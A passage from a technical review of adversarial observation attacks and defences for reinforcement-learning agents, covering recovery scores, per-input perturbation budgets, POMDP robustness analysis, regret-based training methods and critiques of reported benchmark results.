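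Recovery is the increase in attacked return from adding the defence, divided by the return gap without the defence. Suppose an agent's return is 900 without an attack and 300 under attack. If a filter raises the attacked return to 660, the recovery is 360 / 600 = 0.6. If the return is only 420 when the attacker takes the filter into account, the recovery is 120 / 600 = 0.2. The adaptive gap is the difference between the two recoveries, 0.4.

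JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most return against attacks that ignored the defence, but they lost much of this benefit against adaptive attacks. Random noise had a smaller adaptive gap only because it had little benefit to lose, and it sometimes lowered the attacked return. A defence is therefore better judged by how much return it recovers under the adaptive attack than by the size of its adaptive gap, although this recovery may be overestimated if the attacker approximates the defence poorly.

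The recovery score also doesn't measure how the defence affects return when there is no attack. It uses the clean return of the undefended agent, but a filter can blur details that the agent needs. *ARB4WM* suggests that this is why recovery was lowest in a task where the agent balances a thin pole on a cart. To find the defended agent's return gap, a tester would have to measure its return with the filter on and no adversary, then subtract its return under attack.

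## Setting a tolerated loss and finding the perturbations within it

Attacks and certificates both start from a fixed perturbation budget and bound the return an adversary can remove. A designer can instead decide how much return the agent may lose, then find the largest perturbations that keep the loss within that limit. At the junction, an adversary that randomly swaps a share q of the reports causes a return gap of 7.8q. If the designer accepts a loss of 1, q can be at most 1 / 7.8 = 0.128, or about one report in eight.

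Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, took this approach to controllers for physical systems such as vehicles. They wrote the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions on how signals change over time, and searched in simulation for small deviations in the system that caused a violation. This search can prove that a deviation is too large but not that a smaller one is safe, and the same is true of an observation attack.

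### Why a single ε is hard to interpret

Hopper's 11 inputs are in different units. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard version of the task, lists positions in metres, angles in radians, and velocities in metres or radians per second. An ε-ball lets each of them change by up to the same number. Dividing each input by its usual spread removes the units but doesn't account for how much the policy relies on that input.

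Chen and colleagues measured this reliance for a PPO agent by adding a constant to one input at every step and leaving the other ten unchanged. Without the added constant, the agent averaged 3,548 per episode. The table gives its average score over 20 episodes when the constant was added to each of five inputs.

| Shifted input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
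| Leg joint angle | 3,498 | 3,541 | 3,154 | 3,098 |
| Height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

A shift of 0.4 in the observed torso angle makes no clear difference to the score, while the same shift in the torso's observed angular velocity lowers it by 88%. The most sensitive input also depends on the size of the shift. At 0.2, shifting the observed height does the most damage, and shifting the angular velocity lowers the score by only 4%. An adversary could do more damage by varying the shift from step to step or combining several inputs.

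The damage at a given ε also varies widely between agents, as it did in the attacks on HalfCheetah. Even for one agent and one input, a false reading matters more when the robot is about to fall than when it is stable.

### From a tolerated loss to a budget for each input

Chen and colleagues replace ε with a separate budget r_i(s) for each input i in each state s. Their method, PD-NUUS (Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set), makes these budgets as large as possible on average over the states that the clean policy visits. The worst-case gap must stay within a tolerance β, measured in discounted return:

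$$\sup_{\nu}\,\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\right] \le \beta.$$

Let w_ν(s) be how much worse the attacked agent's action in state s is, on average, than following the clean policy. By the performance difference lemma, the constraint is then the same as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\nu}}\left[w_\nu(s)\right] \le (1-\gamma)\beta \quad\text{for every allowed } \nu.$$

With γ = 0.99 and β = 20, the right-hand side is 0.2. The attacked agent's actions may therefore be at most 0.2 worse than the clean policy's, on average over the states it visits.

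Those states depend on the attack, which in turn depends on the budgets that the method is trying to find. Chen and colleagues therefore average over the clean policy's states instead, and add a penalty for changing the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[w_\nu(s) + \alpha\,D_\nu(s)\right] \le (1-\gamma)\beta \quad\text{for every allowed } \nu.$$

D_ν(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and clean action distributions in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, a report that changes the policy a lot uses up tolerance even if the new action looks harmless in the current state. This compensates for the risk that the action will lead to states the clean policy never visits.

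The next step is to approximate the left-hand side by a quadratic function of the shift in each input. The effect of shifting one input can depend on the shifts in the others. To remove this dependence, Chen and colleagues raise the cost of each input enough to cover the interactions. The constraint then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\sum_i\left(|g_i(s)|\,r_i(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}M_i(s)\,r_i(s)^2\right)\right] \le (1-\gamma)\beta.$$

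Here g_i is the rate at which a very small shift changes the expected advantage, and M_i determines how fast the cost grows for larger shifts. M_i includes the penalty, so a larger α raises it. Provided that no budget reaches its upper or lower limit, the solution is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

The number κ is the same for every state and input, and its value makes the budgets use up exactly the allowed cost.

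Suppose there is one state with two inputs, g is 0 for both, and M is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. With γ = 0.99 and β = 20, κ is about 0.57, so the first input, which is more sensitive, gets a budget of 0.14, a quarter of the second's 0.57. The corresponding losses are 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to the allowed 0.2.

If the policy is already close to the best it can do, small changes to its actions help little, and g is near 0. The budgets then grow with the square root of β. For PPO on Hopper, quadrupling the tolerance from β = 5 to β = 20 roughly doubled κ, from 0.458 to 0.906.

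To test an agent, Chen and colleagues first run it without an attack to estimate κ. They then run it under attack, computing the budgets from the true state at each step and letting the adversary choose any report within them. Computing g and M requires the advantage, so they train a separate network alongside each agent to estimate it.

None of this guarantees that the worst-case gap stays within β. Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the original constraint with the penalised one can make the gap exceed β by at most

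$$\frac{\gamma^2 G^2}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where G is the largest absolute advantage of any action. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, the value they used for PPO on Hopper, this is about 3.3 million times G². Even if G were only 0.01, the allowed excess would be 327, more than the agent's whole clean discounted return of 269. The bound also leaves out any error from the quadratic approximation, so the case for PD-NUUS rests on its experiments.

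### Whether the losses stay within the tolerance

Those experiments cover Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four agents on each and tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 40, for 48 settings in all. In each setting, Chen and colleagues ran the same four attacks as in their ε-ball tests and recorded the largest loss. This loss was at most β in 37 settings (77%) and at most 1.25β in 41 (85%). In the other seven, it was between 1.5 and 3.2 times β.

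β predicts the loss much better than ε does. Across the 12 combinations of robot and agent, the largest losses ranged from 0.6 to 253.5 at ε = 0.10, but only from 2.7 to 60.5 at β = 20.

The calibration aims to find the largest perturbations that fit the tolerance, but the 77% figure does not measure how large they are. A method that allowed no perturbations would score 100%. In 17 of the 48 settings, the largest loss was less than half of β, so the budgets may have been too small, or the attacks too weak to use them fully. Chance also affects the results at the smallest tolerances. On HalfCheetah, PPO lost 12.3 at β = 5 but only 3.9 at β = 10, and its clean return has a spread of 57.5.

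Chen and colleagues tested the method with and without the penalty on policy change for all 12 combinations at β = 20 and β = 40. Without the penalty, the loss exceeded β every time, although they used only one attack, PA-AD. On Hopper with β = 20, for example, PPO lost 2.7 with the penalty and 228.7 without it. Without the penalty, the method treats the attacked agent as if it visited the same states as the clean policy, and allows perturbations that send the agent to different states.

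Chen and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, α, by hand for each robot and agent, and the results can be very sensitive to it. The table shows the loss on Hopper under PA-AD at β = 40, with an asterisk marking the α they chose.

| Agent | α | Budgets at their upper limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.015 | 4.9% | 234.7 |
| PPO | 0.15* | 0.1% | 21.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.15 | 4.0% | 189.0 |
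| WocaR-PPO | 0.2* | 1.1% | 21.7 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.0075* | 0.3% | 127.7 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.02 | 0.03% | 17.7 |
| SA-PPO | 0.25* | 7.5% | 29.6 |

Raising α from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced WocaR-PPO's loss from 189.0 to 21.7. Chen and colleagues choose α using diagnostics from clean trajectories and treat a large share of budgets at their upper limit as a warning sign. This sign is unreliable here, since ATLA-PPO's loss was three times β with only 0.3% of its budgets at the limit, while SA-PPO's loss stayed within β with 7.5% at the limit. A tester may therefore have to attack the agent to find a suitable α, although the method was meant to choose the perturbations in advance.

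### A small discounted loss and a large episode loss

The tolerance applies to the discounted return, so it can miss large losses later in the episode. On Hopper at β = 40, the MAD attack caused SA-PPO's largest discounted loss, 30.8. PA-AD caused almost the same discounted loss, 29.7, which is 12% of the clean discounted return, but it reduced the agent's episode return by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198.

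According to the Farama Foundation, a Hopper episode lasts 1,000 steps by default but ends early if the robot falls. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. If the robot earned the same reward at every step, a fall at step 500 would halve its episode return but lower its discounted return by only 0.7%. Under the same assumption, a tolerance of 40 out of SA-PPO's clean discounted return of 256.4 would let an adversary make the robot fall at about step 185 in every episode, which would remove more than four-fifths of its episode return.

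The problem also occurs without falls and at smaller tolerances. On HalfCheetah, where the robot can keep running for the whole episode, WocaR-PPO at β = 20 lost 6% of its discounted return but 41% of its episode return under PA-AD. Chen and colleagues recognise that discounting gives later rewards too little weight and suggest extending the method to average return. A discount factor closer to 1 would also help, because at 0.999 a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight. But κ and α would have to be estimated again, and accurate advantages are harder to learn over such a long horizon.

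Andam and colleagues instead set the tolerance as a share of the agent's clean return, which makes tolerances easier to compare across tasks. They train with this tolerance as a constraint, using values of 10%, 20% and 50%. The constraint limits an estimated upper bound on the discounted gap, but they report episode returns. One Hopper agent trained with a 20% tolerance earned 2,276 without an attack and 1,227 under Robust Sarsa, a loss of 46%. A HalfCheetah agent trained the same way with a 50% tolerance lost only 4%. Discounting may explain part of the mismatch, and the looseness of the bound probably contributes too. The percentage is therefore better treated as a training setting than as a prediction of the loss.

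### Exact answers for small models

In a small problem with a known model, the largest tolerable deviation can be computed with a guarantee. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this for POMDPs, in which the agent already receives imperfect observations. The original observation model Z₀(o | a, s′) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Calibration drift or sensor damage might change it to another model, Z′. The policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory nodes, an action for each node and a rule for choosing the next node after each observation.

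The size of a deviation, δ, is the largest change in any one observation probability. Given a tolerated loss Δ, the problem is to find

$$\max\,\delta \quad\text{such that}\quad V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \le \Delta \;\text{ for every } Z' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } Z_0.$$

V is the policy's return from the start of the task under the given observation model. The difference is therefore a return gap that uses the original sensor as the baseline instead of clean observations.

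Kraske and colleagues solve two versions of the problem. In the "sticky" version, Z′ stays the same throughout the task, as with a permanent sensor fault. In the "non-sticky" version, Z′ can depend on the history, so this version also covers an adversary that adapts during the task. It includes every deviation in the sticky version, so a δ that is safe for the non-sticky version is safe for both.

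The Robust Interval Search algorithm relies on the worst loss never shrinking as δ grows, because a larger δ only adds possible deviations. If δ = 0.5 keeps the loss within Δ, the algorithm tries 0.75, and otherwise it tries 0.25. It keeps halving the interval, and 24 halvings locate the largest δ that keeps the loss within Δ to within one ten-millionth.

Each of these tests requires the worst loss for a given δ. In the non-sticky version, Z′ could differ for every history, but Kraske and colleagues prove that it only needs to depend on the controller's current node. The world state and the node together determine how the task can continue, so the algorithm can work backwards through pairs of states and nodes. At each pair, it shifts as much probability as δ allows towards the observations that lead to the lowest return. This takes polynomial time. In the sticky version, the same Z′ has to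 apply at every node, so the algorithm can't choose the worst observations for each node separately. Solving this version exactly takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP.

Kraske and colleagues tested the non-sticky algorithm on three standard problems. In Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. In Baby, the agent decides when to feed a baby based on whether it is crying. The table shows the largest δ for three tolerated losses.

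| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |

In Tiger, a change of less than five percentage points in the observation probabilities can remove 85% of the return. In RockSample, the worst allowed observations remove only 35%, so any higher tolerance gives δ = 1. To check each result, Kraske and colleagues randomly sampled at least 100,000 extreme deviations, and none caused a loss above the tolerance.

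The non-sticky algorithm took about half an hour on a RockSample problem with 16,385 states, or 1.5 million once combined with the controller's nodes. On a smaller version with 6,273 states, it took about six minutes, while the sticky algorithm took nearly three and a half hours. The sticky algorithm also ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with only 14 states. The largest δ is often only slightly smaller for the non-sticky version than for the sticky one. In a small rover problem built to show the difference, the two values were 0.101 and 0.108.

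In another test, the tolerable deviation distinguishes between two policies that perform equally well with their original sensors. The policies inspect manufactured parts, one using a machine that is 99% accurate and the other a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both wrongly accept about one in 100 faulty parts. For any limit up to about 50% on the rate of wrongly accepted parts, the policy for the less accurate machine can tolerate more measurement error.

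The guarantee covers only observations that were possible in the original model, because an observation with probability 0 under Z₀ must also have probability 0 under Z′. If the sensor at the junction is perfect, no Z′ can include a false report, so the analysis gives δ = 1 even though swapping the reports would reduce the return by 7.8. If the sensor is already wrong 5% of the time, false reports can become more frequent. The extra loss is then 7.8δ, so a tolerated loss of 1 gives δ = 0.128.

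Like ε, δ is a single number for all states. At the same junction, the sensor's error rate could rise by 0.42 if it rose only when the way is Blocked, but by just 0.19 if it rose only when the way is Clear, because Clear junctions are much more common. Kraske and colleagues leave this breakdown by state to future work.

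## Training agents to reduce the gap

A simple way to train an agent against an attack is to subtract λ times the return gap from the clean return and maximise the result. This is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the two returns:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\right] = (1-\lambda)\,J(\pi) + \lambda\,J(\pi_\nu).$$

With λ = 0.2, giving up one point of clean return is worthwhile only if it raises the return under attack by more than four points. If λ is above 1, the clean return has a negative weight.

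When an adversary swaps the reports at the junction, trusting the reports scores 9.4 − 7.8λ, always going scores 7, and always braking scores 4. The best policy therefore trusts the reports if λ is below about 0.31 and always goes if λ is higher.

Computing this score requires an adversary to train against. Belaire and colleagues avoid needing one by replacing the gap with one of their cumulative gaps, CCER or C-ACoE, but the agent may then learn to behave differently than if it had trained on the original gap.

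### Learning from CCER

RAD-DRN, from Belaire and colleagues' *Regret-based Defense*, works like DQN, except that its network predicts the CCER that will follow each action. At each step, it estimates the CCER penalty from ten sampled states close to the observed one.

An agent that only minimised CCER could neglect its task, so they also train an ordinary DQN. A third network then learns when to take the action with the highest value and when to take the one with the lowest CCER. It maximises

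$$V^\pi(z) - \beta\,\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z),$$

where β sets how cautious the agent is.

At the junction, going after a Clear report scores 10 − 30β and braking scores 4, so the agent brakes at every junction once β exceeds 0.2. Always going would earn 7 under attack, compared with 4 for braking, but the agent never learns to do this because all reports are true during training, and going after a Blocked report therefore always earns −20.

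RAD-PPO adapts PPO, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, to reduce CCER. Its advantage is positive when an action leads to less CCER than the policy's average in that state. Unlike the first two methods, RAD-CHT trains against adversaries. It starts with an agent and an adversary that act at random, then repeatedly trains each against a mixture of the other's earlier versions.

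### δ-PPO step by step

In the ACoE paper, Belaire and colleagues replace CCER with C-ACoE and call the resulting algorithm δ-PPO. It has a policy network, a value network and a second prediction network for C-ACoE. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. At each step, form a belief b about the true state and compute the loss R(s_o, a) − R(b, a). Add up the losses from that step onward to get δ̂.
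3. Estimate the ordinary advantage Â from the rewards and the value network.
4. Subtract the penalty to get the combined advantage, Â − λδ̂.
5. Update the policy with PPO's usual rule, using the combined advantage. The rule limits how far one update can change the policy.
6. Train the value network to predict the remaining reward and the second network to predict δ̂.

The penalty δ̂ is the whole remaining sum, without the policy's average subtracted. Belaire and colleagues found that subtracting the average did not improve performance. In a basic policy-gradient method, omitting this subtraction makes updates noisier but does not change their expected direction.

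They also describe a DQN version, which chooses the action with the highest Q(s_o, a) − λδ(s_o, a). This makes RAD-DRN's third network unnecessary.

The effect of the penalty is easier to see in the reward for one step:

$$R(s_o,a) - \lambda\left[R(s_o,a) - R(b,a)\right] = (1-\lambda)\,R(s_o,a) + \lambda\,R(b,a).$$

For a fixed belief, δ-PPO is ordinary PPO with a modified reward. With λ = 0.2, the modified reward is 80% the reward in the observed state and 20% the average reward over the states that might be the true one.

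### Guessing the true state

Belaire and colleagues have two methods, A2B and A3B, for guessing the true state from the current observation. Both assume that the adversary tries to change the agent's action as much as possible.

Adversary-Aware Belief Estimation (A2B) considers states within ε of the observed state s_o. It gives more weight to a candidate s if the agent would act very differently there:

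$$b(s) \propto \exp\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o)\big)\right].$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. Suppose the agent at the junction goes with probability 0.9 when it sees Clear and brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees Blocked. When the agent sees Clear, A2B gives a probability of 0.85 that the way is really Blocked. The correct probability is 1 if the adversary always swaps reports, about 0.03 if it swaps one in five at random, and 0 if there is no adversary. A2B gives 0.85 in all three cases because it ignores how common each state is and always assumes an attack.

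Adversary-Attack-Aware Belief Estimation (A3B) also asks whether the adversary would have had a better option. If the true state were s, the adversary could have sent its most disruptive report, ν(s), which A3B finds with a 50-step PGD search. Each candidate's score compares the actual report with that one:

$$b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}, \qquad z(s) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}.$$

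A state gets a low score if the adversary could have done much better there by reporting something other than s_o. When the agent sees Clear at the junction, its belief in Blocked is 0.73.

If the search finds the most disruptive report, z always lies between 0 and 1. No candidate can then have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another, and with ten candidates none can have more than 23% of the total weight. A3B's belief is therefore spread fairly evenly, which may explain why the number of candidates hardly matters. On HalfCheetah, the agent earned 4,981 under attack with two candidates and 4,986 with ten. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the exponential weights favouring extreme scores, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot be extreme.

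A uniform belief over the ε-ball also makes the penalty weak. If the reward changes almost linearly over the ball, its average there is close to the reward in the observed state, so the penalty is close to zero.

Both methods measure an attack by how much it changes the action, not by how much it reduces the return. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge relying on this measure but found that it worked better than alternatives such as distance between states or minimum reward. The measure also suits their tests because the MAD attack maximises the same kind of divergence.

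Venkatesh and colleagues simulate an attacker during training, so the agent acts on false observations. They compute the training target from the true state and the true next state, so they don't have to guess the true state. At deployment, the agent sees only the reported observations.

### The benchmark results

Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method from different random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes. The tasks were controlling simulated robots in MuJoCo, playing Atari games and driving in the Highway simulator. They used λ = 0.2, a MAD attack with ε = 0.15 and a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1. The table shows the average score without an attack, followed by the score under MAD.

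| Task | No defence | RAD | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 24.8 → 13.6 | 21.0 → 20.6 | 24.8 → 23.1 | 23.8 → 23.2 |
| RoadRunner (Atari) | 42,970 → 18,309 | 42,900 → 29,090 | 44,050 → 38,205 | 44,290 → 41,001 |
| Hopper | 4,128 → 1,110 | 3,473 → 2,783 | 3,710 → 3,240 | 3,766 → 3,370 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 → 680 | 4,743 → 3,922 | 4,760 → 4,636 | 5,341 → 5,025 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 → 1,491 | 4,426 → 4,240 | 5,192 → 4,855 | 5,538 → 4,986 |
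| Ant | 5,620 → 1,288 | 4,780 → 3,647 | 5,511 → 3,824 | 5,580 → 4,071 |

A3B had the highest attacked score in every row. On HalfCheetah, it also did well against perturbations larger than its training radius of 0.1, earning 4,907 under MAD at ε = 0.2, though only 3,896 at 0.3.

The gap under MAD understates how much return A3B can lose. Under PA-AD, the attack that learns to plan ahead, A3B's gap was larger on all four robots, rising from 396 to 1,186 on Hopper and from 552 to 1,060 on HalfCheetah. Belaire and colleagues trained each PA-AD adversary for 500 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. That is at most half the million steps that Chen and colleagues used, so longer training might reveal larger gaps.

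The comparison with older defences is less certain. Both Belaire papers test RADIAL, WocaR and RAD-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and all 18 attacked scores are identical, including their spreads. Belaire and colleagues probably reused the old scores, since the earlier paper used 50 random seeds and the later one used five policies. But the PGD budget is 5/255, or about 0.02, in the earlier paper and 0.1 in the later one. If the older agents faced the smaller budget, A2B and A3B faced a stronger attack, and the comparison may understate their lead under PGD.

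WocaR's clean score on HalfCheetah is 3,993 in the earlier paper and 5,220 in the later one, but its score under MAD is 3,530 in both. Its return gap is therefore 463 or 1,690, depending on which clean score is right.

### Whether A3B beats Protected

The strongest competitor is Protected, the defence that adjusts its mix of policies between test episodes. Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat it under MAD and PGD, with and without adaptation, in every case except Ant, but the scores only partly support this.

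| Robot | Attack | A3B | Protected, adapted | Protected, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | MAD | 3,370 | 2,512 | 2,398 |
| Hopper | PGD | 3,465 | 2,221 | 2,215 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 2,580 | 2,896 | 2,210 |
| Walker2d | MAD | 5,025 | 5,148 | 3,887 |
| Walker2d | PGD | 5,292 | 4,720 | 3,613 |
| Walker2d | PA-AD | 4,931 | 5,803 | 4,480 |
| HalfCheetah | MAD | 4,986 | 4,792 | 4,551 |
| HalfCheetah | PGD | 5,110 | 4,680 | 3,997 |
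| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 4,478 | 4,411 | 2,331 |
| Ant | MAD | 4,071 | 4,440 | 4,264 |
| Ant | PGD | 4,418 | 4,228 | 4,368 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 3,205 | 4,312 | 3,103 |

With adaptation, Protected also leads on Walker2d under MAD, although the difference of 123 is small compared with its spread of 1,416. The claim makes an exception for Ant, but A3B leads there under PGD. Under PA-AD, which the claim does not cover, Protected leads on every robot except HalfCheetah. A3B leads in seven of the 12 comparisons with the adapted version of Protected and in 11 of the 12 with the unadapted version.

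Belaire and colleagues reply that the adapted scores are not a fair comparison, because only Protected adapts over many test episodes. But Protected doesn't always need hundreds of episodes. After ten, it outscored A3B under PA-AD on Hopper (3,221 to 2,580), Walker2d (5,520 to 4,931) and Ant (4,186 to 3,205). Ten episodes were not enough on Walker2d under MAD, where it scored 3,410.

The PA-AD scores may also overstate Protected's robustness. Each of its policies has its own adversary, and Belaire and colleagues sampled from these adversaries instead of training one against the whole adapting system.

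Protected also depends heavily on past observations. When Belaire and colleagues limited it to the current observation, its score under MAD fell to 2,198 on Hopper and 2,241 on HalfCheetah. A3B scored 3,370 and 4,986 without using past observations.

### How much weight to give the penalty

Belaire and colleagues trained further agents on HalfCheetah with different values of λ and tested them under MAD.

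| λ | Clean return | Attacked return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 | 723 |
| 0.19 | 5,578 | 4,971 | 607 |
| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 | 552 |
| 0.21 | 5,557 | 5,002 | 555 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 | 265 |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the gap by more than half, from 552 to 265, but the agent also earns 965 less under attack. The gap shrinks only because the clean return falls even more. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers both returns by about 710 and leaves the gap the same. A designer who chose λ by the gap alone would pick 0.3 or 0.5, although an agent trained with 0.2 earns more both with and without this attack.

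The gap falls most between the ordinary PPO agent, which has no penalty and is not in the table, and δ-PPO with λ = 0.1. It drops from 4,303 to 723, while the clean return drops by only 174. This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small weight, especially since an even belief should make the penalty weak. The experiment does not include δ-PPO with λ = 0, so other differences in training may explain part of the improvement.

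Andam and colleagues point out that training with a fixed λ is a special case of constrained optimisation, in which λ normally changes during training. Their method raises λ when the estimated worst-case return is below the required floor and lowers it when the return is above the floor.

They also prove a bound that suggests a better penalty than one based on immediate rewards:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\right].$$

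The first term adds up the advantages lost at the states the clean policy visits. The second, like the penalty in PD-NUUS, accounts for the attacked agent visiting other states. RADIAL's training objective corresponds to the first term and SA-PPO's to the second, which helps explain why combining them works well. At the fork with the false sign, the first term equals the whole return gap of 0.818.

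Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound. With γ = 0.99, it rises from 19,802 max|R| to 20,000 max|R|, which makes no practical difference.

### Adjusting the strength of training attacks

A designer can also train the agent under attack, but the attack's strength is hard to choose. An agent may learn nothing from an attack that makes the task impossible, and a very weak attack does not make the agent more robust. The right strength can also vary within an episode. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of false observations that could make it impossible to cross a narrow bridge but would do little harm on open ground.

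Their solution is to limit the attack in each state so that a share α of the possible loss remains recoverable. An attack ξ meets this condition if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{wc}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\right].$$

The three values are the best achievable returns under the attack ξ, under the worst attack and without an attack. If the best achievable return is 20 under the worst attack and 100 without an attack, α = 0.6 means an agent adapted to ξ must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

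The bracket compares the optimal values with and without an attack. It is not a return gap, because the best policy may differ between the two cases. These optimal values are unknown in practice, so Schott and colleagues use a reference policy that slowly follows the agent during training. The bracket then becomes the reference policy's value without an attack minus its value under a maximum-strength attack.

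A standard gradient method chooses the direction of the perturbation, and a learned critic predicts the return at different strengths. The training procedure tries 40 strengths, from 0.3 downwards, and takes the largest that satisfies the condition as the limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, with 99% of draws falling below the limit. The average draw is about 22% of the limit, so most training attacks are much weaker than α allows.

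Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with three random seeds. They started from an agent trained for 20 million steps without attacks, then trained it for 30 million more under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns both without an attack and at every attack strength in the main comparison. With two other kinds of attack, agents trained for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent at that strength, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

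This evidence is promising, but the test was narrow. The evaluation used the same kind of attacks as training and included no learned adversary like PA-AD. The largest test perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.2. Changing each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs by an ε of 0.15 gives an L2 norm of 0.62, although the two experiments may scale their inputs differently.

Like λ, α sets a trade-off between clean and attacked returns. Roughly, a lower clean return is worthwhile if the worst-case return rises by more than α/(1 − α) times the drop in clean return. With α = 0.6, losing 10 points of clean return is worthwhile only if the worst-case return rises by more than 15 points.

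### Damage to the values of other actions

Robust training may harm agents in a way that neither the clean nor the attacked return measures. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that robust training damages what agents learn about the actions they do not take. Korkmaz uses "counterfactual value" to mean the value of an action that the agent could have chosen but didn't, whereas the counterfactual in Adversarial Counterfactual Error (ACoE) is the return that the same policy would have earned without the adversary.

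The methods that Korkmaz criticises train the agent to keep the same best action throughout the ε-ball. One way is to widen the gap between the best action's estimated value and the next-highest. Korkmaz proves that this can make the agent overestimate the best action's value and rank the other actions in the wrong order. For example, suppose the true values of three actions are 1, 0.30 and 0.28. Estimating them as 1.05, 0.285 and 0.294 is less accurate but gives a lower total training loss, because the highest competing value falls from 0.30 to 0.294. The agent still chooses the best action, but it ranks the third-best above the second-best.

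To test this in Atari games, Korkmaz forced agents to take their second-ranked action in randomly chosen states, and in a separate test their last-ranked action. The table shows the fraction of the score lost, averaged over all shares of states from 0 to 1.

| Game | Agent | Second-ranked action | Last-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
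| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, taking the second-ranked action should do less harm than taking the last-ranked one. For the robust agents, it did more harm in all three games. For the ordinary agents, it did less harm in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but the difference in Freeway was too small to be meaningful. Korkmaz reports a similar pattern for RADIAL in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*.

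The reversed order within each robust agent is stronger evidence than the comparison between agents, since a robust agent might lose more because it recovers less well from any mistake. The test also does not match the definition of a Q-value. Q(s, a) describes one different action followed by normal play, while the averages include runs in which the agent takes the wrong action in most or all states.

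These errors do not necessarily lower the return while the agent keeps choosing its best action. They matter when an attack changes the action, because a robust agent may then lose more from each mistake. They also make the agent's own critic unreliable for estimating the return gap, since the performance difference lemma relies on the values of the actions that the clean policy would not choose.

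Korkmaz did not test agents trained on CCER or C-ACoE. The DQN version of δ-PPO learns Q and δ in separate networks, so it may avoid this damage.

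## Comparing agents by the gap

An agent with a smaller return gap can fairly be called less brittle, but it is not always the better agent to use. In 2018, Behzadan and Munir wrote that the field's measures of robustness were generally ad hoc and that attacks were usually judged by average return. Some newer benchmarks instead report the drop from each agent's own clean score. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests 21 models that use software tools, labels a larger drop "more brittle".

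A policy that ignores its observations is the simplest counterexample, since its gap is always 0. At the junction, the policy that always goes crashes whenever the way is Blocked, which is one time in ten. The policy that follows the reports never crashes when they are true and crashes one time in ten when they are swapped, so the policy with no gap is never the safer of the two.

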